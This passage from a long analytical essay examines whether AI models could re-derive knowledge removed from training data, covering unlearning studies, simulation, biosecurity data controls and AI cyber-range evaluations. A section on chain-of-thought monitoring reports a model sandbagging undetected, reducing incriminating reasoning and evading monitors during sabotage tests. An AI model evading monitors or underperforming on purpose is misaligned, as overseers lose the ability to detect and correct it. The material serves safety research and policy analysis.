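Suppose the missing fact, T, follows from a and b together, from a and c together, or from d alone. Deleting only T leaves all three routes to it open. To close them, a developer also has to delete at least one statement from each route. The smallest set that works is a and d, since a is part of two routes. Deleting b, c and d also works, but removes one more statement.

Longer reasoning adds routes to T. Suppose a stronger model can also reach T by combining b, e and f. Deleting a and d leaves that route open, and the smallest effective removal grows to three statements, such as a, b and d. A filter that was sufficient for one model may therefore fail for its successor, even if both train on the same text. The model must also be unable to derive the deleted statements again. If a follows from g and h, the developer has to delete g or h too, even if both are textbook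 science.

Wu and colleagues defined the idea precisely. Given a set of facts and a set of rules, they count a fact as "deeply" forgotten only if the rules can't be used to deduce it from the facts that remain. Their test covered 100 fictitious people, 400 family relationships and 48 rules. For more than half of the facts, a search program found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would make the target fact impossible to deduce. The team then tried four unlearning methods on four small models. The methods could suppress a single target fact, but they either left it deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

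Unlearning is imperfect, and Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that a model that had never seen the material would have the same problem. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer can remove every mention of tigers from the training data, but the model still needs "big" and "striped" to discuss zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about it. Because the user has to know what to describe, the example shows more about how a model can extend a user's knowledge than about how it could discover tigers unaided.

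### What it costs to close the routes

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured the drawbacks of unlearning in two models, Qwen (27 billion parameters) and Gemma (31 billion). The team used facts about Harry Potter characters, such as who is whose sister, and chose for each model the 100 that could be inferred in the most ways. A search program questioned the model about related characters and mapped the chains of facts that implied each target. The team then made the model unlearn the target alone, the target and every supporting fact on the map, or the target and the minimum set of facts needed to break every chain.

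The table gives results for one of the five unlearning methods they tried. The first score for each model runs from 0, if the routes are as strong as before unlearning, to 1, if all of them are broken. The second is the share of nearby questions that the model still answers as it did before.

| What the model unlearned | Qwen, routes broken | Qwen, nearby answers kept | Gemma, routes broken | Gemma, nearby answers kept |
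|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |
| Target and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing all the supporting facts blocked nearly every inference route, but it also destroyed much of Gemma's other knowledge about the same characters. With two of the other methods, Gemma lost all its correct answers to related questions and scored zero on a general reasoning test. The most limited removal did far less damage, but it left many inference routes in Gemma at least partly open.

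The search also missed some routes. Searching for names in the model's internal activity as well as in its answers confirmed 66% more routes in Gemma, so a developer who only questions a model will overlook many. Forgetting also became less thorough as the number of targets grew. In Qwen, the average score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

These scores measure how confidently a model still answers questions about the supporting facts, not whether it could combine them. The novels are also an easy case, because they have a limited cast and everyone understands how families work. Nobody has a complete list of the rules by which one scientific statement supports another, so a developer could not be sure of having found every way to infer a technical fact.

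### Following a long route without a mistake

A route is useful only if the model can follow it to the end. If a derivation has twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole chain with probability

> 0.95^20 ≈ 36%

A model that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 20-step derivation 36% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable completes it 82% of the time. The difference grows with the number of steps. Over 200 steps, a model that is 95% reliable succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts, one that is 99% reliable succeeds 13% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 82% of the time. Modest improvements in reliability can therefore make much longer derivations feasible.

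Repetition also helps. Ten independent attempts at the twenty-step problem, each with a 36% chance, produce at least one success with probability

> 1 − (1 − 0.36)^10 ≈ 99%

But on average more than six of the ten answers are wrong. Without a verifier, a user who picks one at random does no better than with a single attempt. If the wrong answers all differ, the user can look for an answer that recurs, but this fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

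Harder derivations need a more accurate verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. About 92% of the answers it accepts for the twenty-step problem are right. On a harder problem, where only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it accepts about fifty wrong answers for each right one.

Models can correct some of their own errors, so real chains may succeed more often than this calculation from single-step reliability suggests. But failures are often not independent. If step twelve requires a measured value that the filter removed, every attempt will stall there or rely on a guess, and more attempts help only if a verifier can test the guesses.

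### What models can derive in mathematics

Mathematics suits reasoning better than any other subject, because its theorems follow from axioms and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Models' results in mathematics therefore indicate how far they can reason when they need no measurements and their work can be checked reliably.

AI models can reason very far in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. The following month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included proofs written in Lean, a language that lets software check them. The company cautioned that results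 without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

These results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what they have read. But the models had presumably read a lot of mathematics, including work close to the problems they solved, and a model trained on filtered data would have less related work to draw on. A proof checker also confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. In an experimental science, a flawless derivation from a wrong value gives a wrong answer, and detecting the error requires a measurement.

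### Inference during training

A model can also infer unstated facts during training, without writing out any steps. *Connecting the Dots* tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning models on examples that each held a small part of the evidence. In one of its five tasks, the examples gave distances between known cities and an unnamed one. The fine-tuned model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris, although no example named it. In some tasks, the fine-tuned model succeeded where a model given the same examples in its prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

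*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studied inference in the other direction, from an observation to the fact that explains it. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots, but not on their conversations. The model could then identify at least one chatbot from examples of its replies. The paper also cites work in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked.

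Both experiments gave the model a concentrated set of relevant examples shortly before the test. Hints about a filtered subject would be scattered through billions of pages on other subjects, and nobody has shown that a model combines those equally well. The chains of reasoning were also short. Locating a city from distances takes one kind of geometrical reasoning, whereas a technical fact may depend on many kinds of reasoning. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. If they do, one reason could be that they make better use of scattered hints.

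### Questions that take several steps

A developer who tests a model only with direct questions may miss knowledge that the model can still use. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how often this happens. They applied six unlearning methods to three open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then asked both direct questions and ones that needed several steps. For example, if a model was supposed to have forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship.

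Of the six types of multi-step question, some required the model to follow a chain of facts, some to eliminate all the alternatives but one, and others to reason backwards from a false consequence. One common unlearning method reduced the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model by 72% on direct questions, but by only 31% on elimination questions and 27% on backward ones. Another method made the model more accurate on backward questions than it had been before unlearning.

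Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the unlearned knowledge without giving the models any new information. They sampled many answers instead of taking the most probable one, repeated key words from the question, or stored the weights at lower precision, which can erase the small changes that unlearning makes. They recovered a larger share of the knowledge with multi-step questions than with direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons across all the models and methods.

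This is strong evidence that direct questions overstate how much a model has forgotten, but much weaker evidence that models can derive what they lack. To answer the question about Louis Joseph without guessing, a model has to use the fact that he was a citizen of France, so a correct answer suggests that the fact was still in the weights. The model may also have guessed, since there are few continents and the name sounds French. A filtered model that never learned the fact could not recover it this way.

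The benchmark also shows why developers can't simply suppress the reasoning. On one of the two datasets, the method that removed the most knowledge from the 8-billion-parameter model also halved its score on a general reasoning test, while the method that preserved nearly all of its reasoning ability removed little of the knowledge.

### No published test of a filtered model that reasons at length

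No published experiment seems to have trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered text, taught both to reason at length, and compared what they could work out. O'Brien and colleagues ruled out one explanation for their results, that the filtered models were unused to exam questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any with sensitive biology, and the filtered model still did significantly worse on the biology proxy. This training taught the models the test format, but did not allow them to reason at length before answering.

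More recent work doesn't fill the gap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. It then measured how much computing time further training takes to restore the lost performance. This helps judge how durable a filter is, but it doesn't involve deriving anything from general science.

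The nearest case may be OpenAI's gpt-oss, which reasons before it answers. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective for this model. Reasoning may have filled the gaps, but the filter may just as easily have missed too much. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes such results hard to compare.

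### The debate over re-derivation

People have argued this point without a direct test. When O'Brien announced the *Deep Ignorance* results on an AI safety forum, a commenter objected that a user could describe what a forbidden device should do instead of naming it, and the model might work out the rest from general science. The commenter admitted that language models had so far been bad at this kind of invention, but thought the task might require less invention than it seems. General text contains "shadows" of the removed knowledge, such as engineering principles, published experiments and news stories, and the model may only have to assemble them. On this view, a developer could prevent reconstruction only by removing most of physics and chemistry or by weakening the model's reasoning, because the model would reconstruct dangerous knowledge with the same skills that make it useful.

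Another commenter suggested that any model so easily kept ignorant can't be very intelligent. Others on the forum added that people worked out every existing dangerous technology once, so a sufficiently capable model could do it again.

Defenders of filtering answer that nobody has shown a model doing this. One participant also suspected that models find it disproportionately hard to invent something by reasoning when they have learned nothing like it. O'Brien pointed out that Anthropic's results agreed with his team's but were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's negative ones, and asked for studies of how filtering works as models grow.

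The objection is right about derivable knowledge, and the mathematical results of 2026 have made it much stronger than it was when the commenter called models poor inventors. But the argument from history doesn't show that a model could replace experiments with more reasoning. The people who first developed these technologies succeeded by combining theory with work in laboratories and at test sites, which they used to find out what theory left open.

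Developers could also respond to a successful derivation by finding out which training documents made it possible. *Bergson* (2026) describes software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data and reports a somewhat encouraging test. The software's developers fine-tuned one of O'Brien's filtered models on 130 million tokens, mostly from sensitive biology papers, and identified the tokens that had most improved its score on the proxy test. Repeating the training without the top 10% raised the model's error about 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10% did. But in this test the model had relearned the subject from papers that discuss it directly. If a model had derived a fact from general science, the most influential documents might well be textbooks, which the developer would want to keep.

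### Whether a monitor would notice

Some participants in the forum debate think filtering would be worthwhile even if models could re-derive what it removes. A model that learned a hazardous fact in training can state it immediately, without visible reasoning, but one that has to derive the fact will probably need to write out many intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought. Another program can read these steps and stop the model before it finishes.

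This depends on the written steps accurately recording the reasoning, which developers can't assume. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

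OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a long derivation would still be detectable, as the forum argument assumes. But the model's more detailed safety document, quoted by The Stack, reports "significantly lower" monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the decline was not limited to short answers.

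Most of these tests also concern a different problem, namely whether a model can conceal its own misconduct when someone instructs it to. A model that helps a user with a derivation may have no reason to conceal anything. The monitor's main difficulty would then be recognising the danger, since each step might look like ordinary science, much as each of the articles that Kidder sent to Bethe looked harmless.

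Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If other companies take the technique further, models might do most of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Inferences that a model makes during training, as in *Connecting the Dots*, already leave no written steps.

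Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, whose users can switch off monitoring and any other screening. Nobody would then be watching what these models work out by reasoning.

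## Simulation and computational design

A model gets stuck when its reasoning requires a value that it never learned and can't work out in words. If a computer can calculate the value, nobody has to measure it or find a document that reports it. Computers already calculate many values that scientists once had to measure, but most of the programs that do this rely on earlier measurements, which a newcomer with a textbook and a computer may not have.

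### Three ways to compute a fact

A simulation from *first principles* uses only the laws of physics and a few constants of nature. The two atoms of a hydrogen molecule, for example, sit about 74 picometres (trillionths of a metre) apart. To calculate this bond length, a chemist solves the equations of quantum mechanics for a series of trial distances and picks the distance with the lowest energy, without using any measurement of hydrogen molecules. By the 1960s, such calculations were accurate enough to correct an experiment. Włodzimierz Kołos and Lutosław Wolniewicz calculated the energy needed to pull the two atoms apart, and their answer differed from the best measurement by about one part in 10,000. The spectroscopist Gerhard Herzberg measured the energy again and found that the calculation was right.

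For larger systems the full equations take too much computation, so scientists use *calibrated* simulations, in which theory supplies the structure and measurements supply some of the numbers. A weather forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes several kilometres wide and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how air moves between them. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so forecasters represent them with simplified formulae and adjust the numbers in those formulae until the forecasts match past weather. Forecasters also need today's winds and temperatures to start from.

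With calibration, one measurement can answer many questions. Suppose that heat reaches the middle of a loaf only by conduction, so that baking time grows with the square of the loaf's thickness. If a 10-centimetre loaf takes 40 minutes, a 12-centimetre loaf takes

> 40 × (12 ÷ 10)² ≈ 58 minutes

A filter that removed all but one of the recorded baking times would achieve little here, because a baker could calculate the rest with the formula. But the formula may fail for a steam oven or a very wet dough, and then the baker would need to bake another test loaf.

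A *learned* model is trained on a large database of measured examples instead of being built from equations for the process. Protein structure prediction is the best-known case. A protein's chain of amino acids folds into a shape that follows from physics in principle, but simulating the folding is far too slow for most proteins. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. It also compares a protein with related proteins in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded shape. In a blind competition, AlphaFold 2 typically predicted the position of a protein's backbone to within about the width of an atom.

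The same question can be answered by simulating the physics or by learning from data. GraphCast, a weather model from 2023, was trained on 39 years of weather records and beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. It needed no equations for the atmosphere, but it still depended on physics indirectly, because meteorologists had used a conventional simulation to fill gaps in the records.

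### How accurate computed chemistry is

Chemists can calculate the properties of small molecules about as accurately as they can measure them. The computation needed for the standard high-accuracy method grows with roughly the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes about 128 (2^7) times as much. For larger molecules, chemists use faster but less accurate approximations.

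Small errors in energy matter a great deal for predicting how fast a reaction runs. Molecules have to get over an energy barrier to react, and the rate depends exponentially on its height. At room temperature, an error of E kilocalories per mole in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of

> e^(E ÷ 0.593)

At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in a calculated activation energy, which chemists call "chemical accuracy", makes the predicted rate wrong by a factor of about five. An error of 3, which is common for the faster methods, makes it wrong by a factor of almost 160. Comparisons between two similar reactions are more reliable because the errors partly cancel. Calculation can therefore often rule out a reaction or show which of two is likely to be faster, but the actual reaction time has to be measured by experiment.

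Learned models avoid much of this computation. In 2019 a program called the Molecular Transformer correctly predicted the main product for about 90% of the reactions in a standard test set drawn from American patents. That figure overstates its accuracy on unfamiliar reactions, because many of the test reactions closely resembled ones in the training data. Accuracy drops when researchers keep similar reactions from appearing in both sets. Yields are much harder to predict than products, because patents seldom report failures and may leave out details that affect the yield.

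Some everyday properties are also hard to compute. For ordinary organic compounds, predicted melting points are typically wrong by 30 to 40°C, and predicted solubility in water is often wrong by a factor of several. Both properties depend on how molecules pack in a crystal, where small energy differences determine the result. A chemist with a sample can measure a melting point in minutes, so prediction is most useful for compounds that nobody has made yet.

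### American nuclear weapons after testing ended

The most expensive attempt to replace experiments with computation began when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. It had carried out more than 1,000 tests, about one a week at the height of the Cold War. The replacement program, known as stockpile stewardship, was meant to keep the existing weapons reliable without exploding any. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) is an insider's history of the program. Victor Reis led the group that planned it while he was an assistant secretary of energy.

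The planners thought they had about ten years before the few remaining designers with test experience retired. In that time they wanted computers 10,000 times faster than the best of 1993, or 100 trillion calculations a second, and they met that target. The present machine, El Capitan, performs 1.7 billion billion calculations a second, according to Reporter.gr's *Πώς οι ΗΠΑ δοκιμάζουν τα πυρηνικά τους χωρίς πραγματικές εκρήξεις*, a Greek news report. That is 17,000 times the target.

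The growth of computing for AI won't automatically make such simulations easier, because they need high-precision arithmetic, which AI mostly doesn't need. Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) reports that managers at Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories, worry about where to find suitable chips.

Even with these computers, the laboratories did not calculate a weapon's behaviour from first principles. According to *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an anthropologist's study of Los Alamos, stewardship combined simulations with experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, inspections of stored weapons, and archived data from old tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore, Los Alamos labs complete first 3-D simulation of full-system nuclear weapon* still described simulation as working together with experiments and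 past test data.

A review by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, shows how much the programs depended on those data. About two decades after the last test, the programs' developers acknowledged that they could not yet robustly predict several key phenomena without calibrating the programs to experiments, one problem at a time. In one analysis, the choice of physical model affected the results more than the adjustable numbers within a model did. Staff also found that replacing one component with a more modern version made the results less accurate, possibly because errors in the old version had cancelled out errors elsewhere in the program. If so, a simulation can match past tests because its errors cancel out, and then fail on something new.

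The laboratories relied less on adjusted numbers as the physics improved. Better programs could also explain archived measurements that had puzzled the people who made them. But the programs are most reliable for designs close to those already tested. Zimmerman and Dorn, in *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, judged that the United States could introduce new weapons without testing if they used concepts similar to those proven in past tests.

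Simulations can be wrong further from the tested range, as they were in a public experiment at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore. The facility was supposed to produce fusion that released more energy than the laser delivered. According to Reis and colleagues, simulations with the best programs of the time indicated that this was feasible. The facility's former director expected success by late 2012, but the results fell short of the simulations. Small imperfections mattered much more than anyone had appreciated. The laboratory succeeded in December 2022, after another decade of experiments.

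A newcomer would not have the archive of 1,000 tests, so the stewardship programme is poor evidence that a newcomer could replace testing with computation. However, a cruder weapon would tolerate larger errors.

### What the designers doubted

Many weapon designers opposed the change. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos at the time, recalls in Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons is More Important Than Ever* that they were "extremely skeptical" and that he overruled them.

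Some nuclear weapons designers worried that simulations make inexperienced people overconfident. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson recalls a senior designer who compared a novice using a simulation program to a drunk driver who is sure of his judgement. The sociologist Sherry Turkle heard the same comparison in interviews described in The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality*. Older designers had written their own programs, but younger ones often borrowed code without understanding every part of it. A Los Alamos designer whom Turkle calls Adam Luft trusted a result only if he could get into the underlying code and test one part against another.

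Luft distinguished between verifying a simulation, which means checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validating it, which means checking that the equations are the right ones. In the bread example, anyone can verify with a calculator that the formula gives 58 minutes, but somebody has to bake the loaf to find out whether heat reaches the middle by conduction alone. Luft thought validation was the hard part, and that for nuclear weapons "proof is not an option".

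The laboratories later became much more confident. On Gusterson's last visit to Livermore, designers told him that the simulations agreed with the new experiments and that the designers themselves largely agreed with one another. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if they all rely on the same programs and the same old data. Gusterson also points out that within a decade the laboratory had gone from insisting that tests were essential to saying that they weren't. In the meantime it had gained a new mission, the stewardship programme, whose budget started at $4.5 billion a year and had passed $8 billion by the time he wrote.

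Ray Kidder, the Livermore designer who had testified for *The Progressive*, had argued before the ban that the country didn't need tests, but he also criticised stewardship because it lets weapons change gradually as the laboratories refurbish them. He wanted to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, so that nobody would have to trust a simulation of a new one.

Tests had also shown who was a good designer. One designer told McNamara that experts now certify the weapons every year, but nobody had worked out how to certify those experts' successors. This problem adds to the loss of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi expected.

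### Protein and genome models

Biology relies on learned models more than nuclear physics does because living systems have too many interacting parts to simulate from first principles, and because biology has very large databases to train models on. AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predicted protein structures, while laboratories have measured a few hundred thousand. Newer models predict more than the shape of a single protein. Boltz-2, an open model from 2025, predicts how strongly a small molecule such as a drug binds to a protein. Its developers report that it comes close to the accuracy of detailed physical simulation and runs about 1,000 times faster.

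Models that predict protein shapes work best when the answer resembles one that has already been measured, and they are less reliable on proteins with few known relatives. Even a correct shape isn't enough to determine what a protein does in a living cell.

A genome language model is trained to predict the next letter of DNA, much as an ordinary language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, drew on a dataset of 8.8 trillion letters from all domains of life, according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025). That is 16 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their text models. Organisms with damaging mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, so those mutations are rare in the data and the model gives them a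 low probability. These probabilities help predict which changes to a human gene are likely to cause disease. Evo 2's developers report more than 90% accuracy for variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

If Crick was right that evolution's accidents have to be observed, the sequences used to train a genome model in effect supply many of those observations, and the model learns from them without textbook descriptions.

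Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also left out viral data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 became noticeably worse on tests about viruses and that Evo 2 did poorly on predictions about viruses that infect humans. Later work found that further training on viral data can restore part of the lost ability, so excluding the data offers only limited protection once a model's weights are public.

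The first result resembles what Rathi and Radford found when they filtered medicine out of text. Trillions of letters of genetic sequence from other forms of life did not make up for the missing viruses, which suggests that much of what a model needs to know about viruses must be learned and can't be reasoned out from general biology.

### What a filter on text misses

A database could list the flour, weight, oven temperature and baking time of 100,000 loaves, with no recipes or explanations. A model trained on it could predict the baking time of a loaf that nobody has baked, as long as the data included similar loaves. Even if a developer removed every cookbook from a language model's training text, a user would still get a good baking time if the language model could use the baking model as a tool.

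Learned scientific models likewise move contingent facts out of text. A laboratory deposits its measurements in a database, a developer trains a model on the database, and the measured facts become available to anyone who can run that model, even if no document states them in words. The pretraining filters that O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues tested would not catch these facts, because the filters look for hazardous language, and a list of technical terms cannot flag a file that contains only sequences or numbers.

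The tool's user still has to know which question to ask, put it in the right form, and recognise a prediction that is probably wrong. A filtered language model may be bad at these tasks in a hazardous subject, so filtering could still make the tool harder to use. I know of no published experiment that measures how much harder. Many predictions also need a laboratory test before anyone can rely on them, although automated laboratories may make such tests easier to get.

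A developer who wants to withhold such a fact therefore has to control the database, the scientific model or the laboratory, as well as the text.

### Restricting access to the most sensitive data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose to control the databases. They argue that computing and programming skill are now widely available, whereas producing biological data still takes money and expertise. Their framework has five "Biosecurity Data Levels". Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The higher levels cover data about certain viruses, with tighter restrictions on data more likely to teach a model about dangerous traits.

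At level 1, a data provider would log who downloads what and limit bulk downloads. At level 2, users would also have to prove their identity. At levels 3 and 4, they would also need approval for a particular use and would work inside a "trusted research environment", where researchers bring their programs to the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. England's OpenSAFELY system already gives researchers access to health records this way. For the most hazardous data, researchers would also be unable to take away the weights of any model they trained.

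An independent board would write rules binding both private companies and scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. These provisions are based on experience with human genetic data, where committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, can take months to grant access.

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related article in *Science*, presents the specific restrictions as an expansion of that call and recommends that governments reassess them regularly. Axios also points to a contrasting policy, the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims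 to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets.

Restrictions could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the framework would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That seems sensible, but early data are most useful before anyone is sure how significant an outbreak is, so the exemption's value would depend largely on how quickly somebody could grant it.

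The proposal also covers only newly created data. Data that is already public would stay public, and a country that did not adopt the rules could publish new data for everyone. Some of the technical safeguards are immature. Bloomfield and colleagues say that hidden watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that keeping data hidden throughout a research process may be impossible.

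Others would control the models instead. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes sorting biological AI tools by risk and checking who uses the riskier ones. This could cover a model trained on public data if its developer has not released the weights. The two approaches are compatible, and data controls would help most with open models, whose developers can't check who uses them.

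The framework's central assumption is that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest risk from data that link genetic sequences to measured effects, because living systems are too complicated and noisy for sequences alone to reveal those effects. They concede that several models already predict some properties of viruses from sequences alone. If models can infer enough from the sequences that remain open, restricting the measurements will achieve much less than Bloomfield and colleagues hope, and they say the framework's levels would then need revision. They call for experiments that test this by training models with and without particular kinds of data.

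## Cybersecurity, where answers can be checked at once

A simulation of a weapon or a loaf can be wrong because it leaves something out, but a copy of a program behaves like the original if it runs under the same conditions. A model looking for a mistake in a program can therefore test its guesses on a copy, often within seconds. General programming skill and access to the program can make up for much of the knowledge a pretraining filter would remove.

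### How software differs from nature

People write the rules of software in code, so a programmer can find out how a program handles dates by reading the lines that do it. Biologists, by contrast, had to work out the genetic code by experiment.

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. This is wrong for 2100, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A model that knows this rule can spot the mistake in the code without having read anything about the program, and can confirm it by entering 29 February 2100, which the program wrongly accepts. The calendar rule alone wouldn't reveal that the programmer had made this mistake, but the code contains it, so anyone who has the program has the information needed to find it.

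A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that lets someone do something the owner did not permit, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. A filter can delete every article about a vulnerability without changing the vulnerable program.

Reading a program's code doesn't reveal everything it will do. Large programs have millions of lines, and no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever misbehave in a particular way. People and models have to search for flaws, partly by trial. This is practical because running a program quickly shows whether a guess is right. At one test a second, a computer can run 1,024 tests in 17 minutes, while the potter who tested one glaze a day needed almost three years to try that many recipes.

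Unlike the laws of chemistry, software can also be changed. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, descriptions of the flaw lose most of their value to an attacker. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Even unfiltered training text rarely describes them, so a model has to find them itself.

### The cost of removing programming knowledge

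Security writing is a small part of the web. *RedSage* (2026) describes using a classifier to pick out cybersecurity pages from a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left a mixed collection of about 46.8 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the corpus. A filter would have to delete the duplicates as well, but it would still remove only a small share of the corpus.

Removing programming from the training data would reduce a model's usefulness far more, because writing code is one of the main uses of language models. Ordinary code also comes with bug reports, tests and corrections, many of which show a flaw next to its repair. Deleting them would make the model worse at programming, but keeping them would leave a lot of security knowledge in the data.

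Developers have trouble separating the two even with tools that examine each conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company now lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form programmers write, because finding bugs is core to writing secure software. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers do this more often than defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may interrupt legitimate work, including some that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

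### Taking over simulated networks

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that the model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

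In May, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If the older and newer checkpoints were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between them, in the newer one's favour, almost one time in five. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

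AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

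These estimates are for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens. The token limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure how capable the best models are. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

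The designers of The Last Ones deliberately included weaknesses that are common in real networks, so a model could get far by recognising things it had read about. Zero Energy, a harder range, has stronger protections and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off internet access, so the models could not look anything up.

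The models had to investigate the network as well as recall facts about computers. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), "they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and few laboratory sciences allow so many experiments so cheaply.

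Zero Energy was still easier than a real attack in several ways. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and one standard protection was switched off for technical reasons. Nobody was watching for intruders, whereas on a live network a failed attempt may alert the defenders, which makes trial and error riskier for the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

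### Flaws in real software

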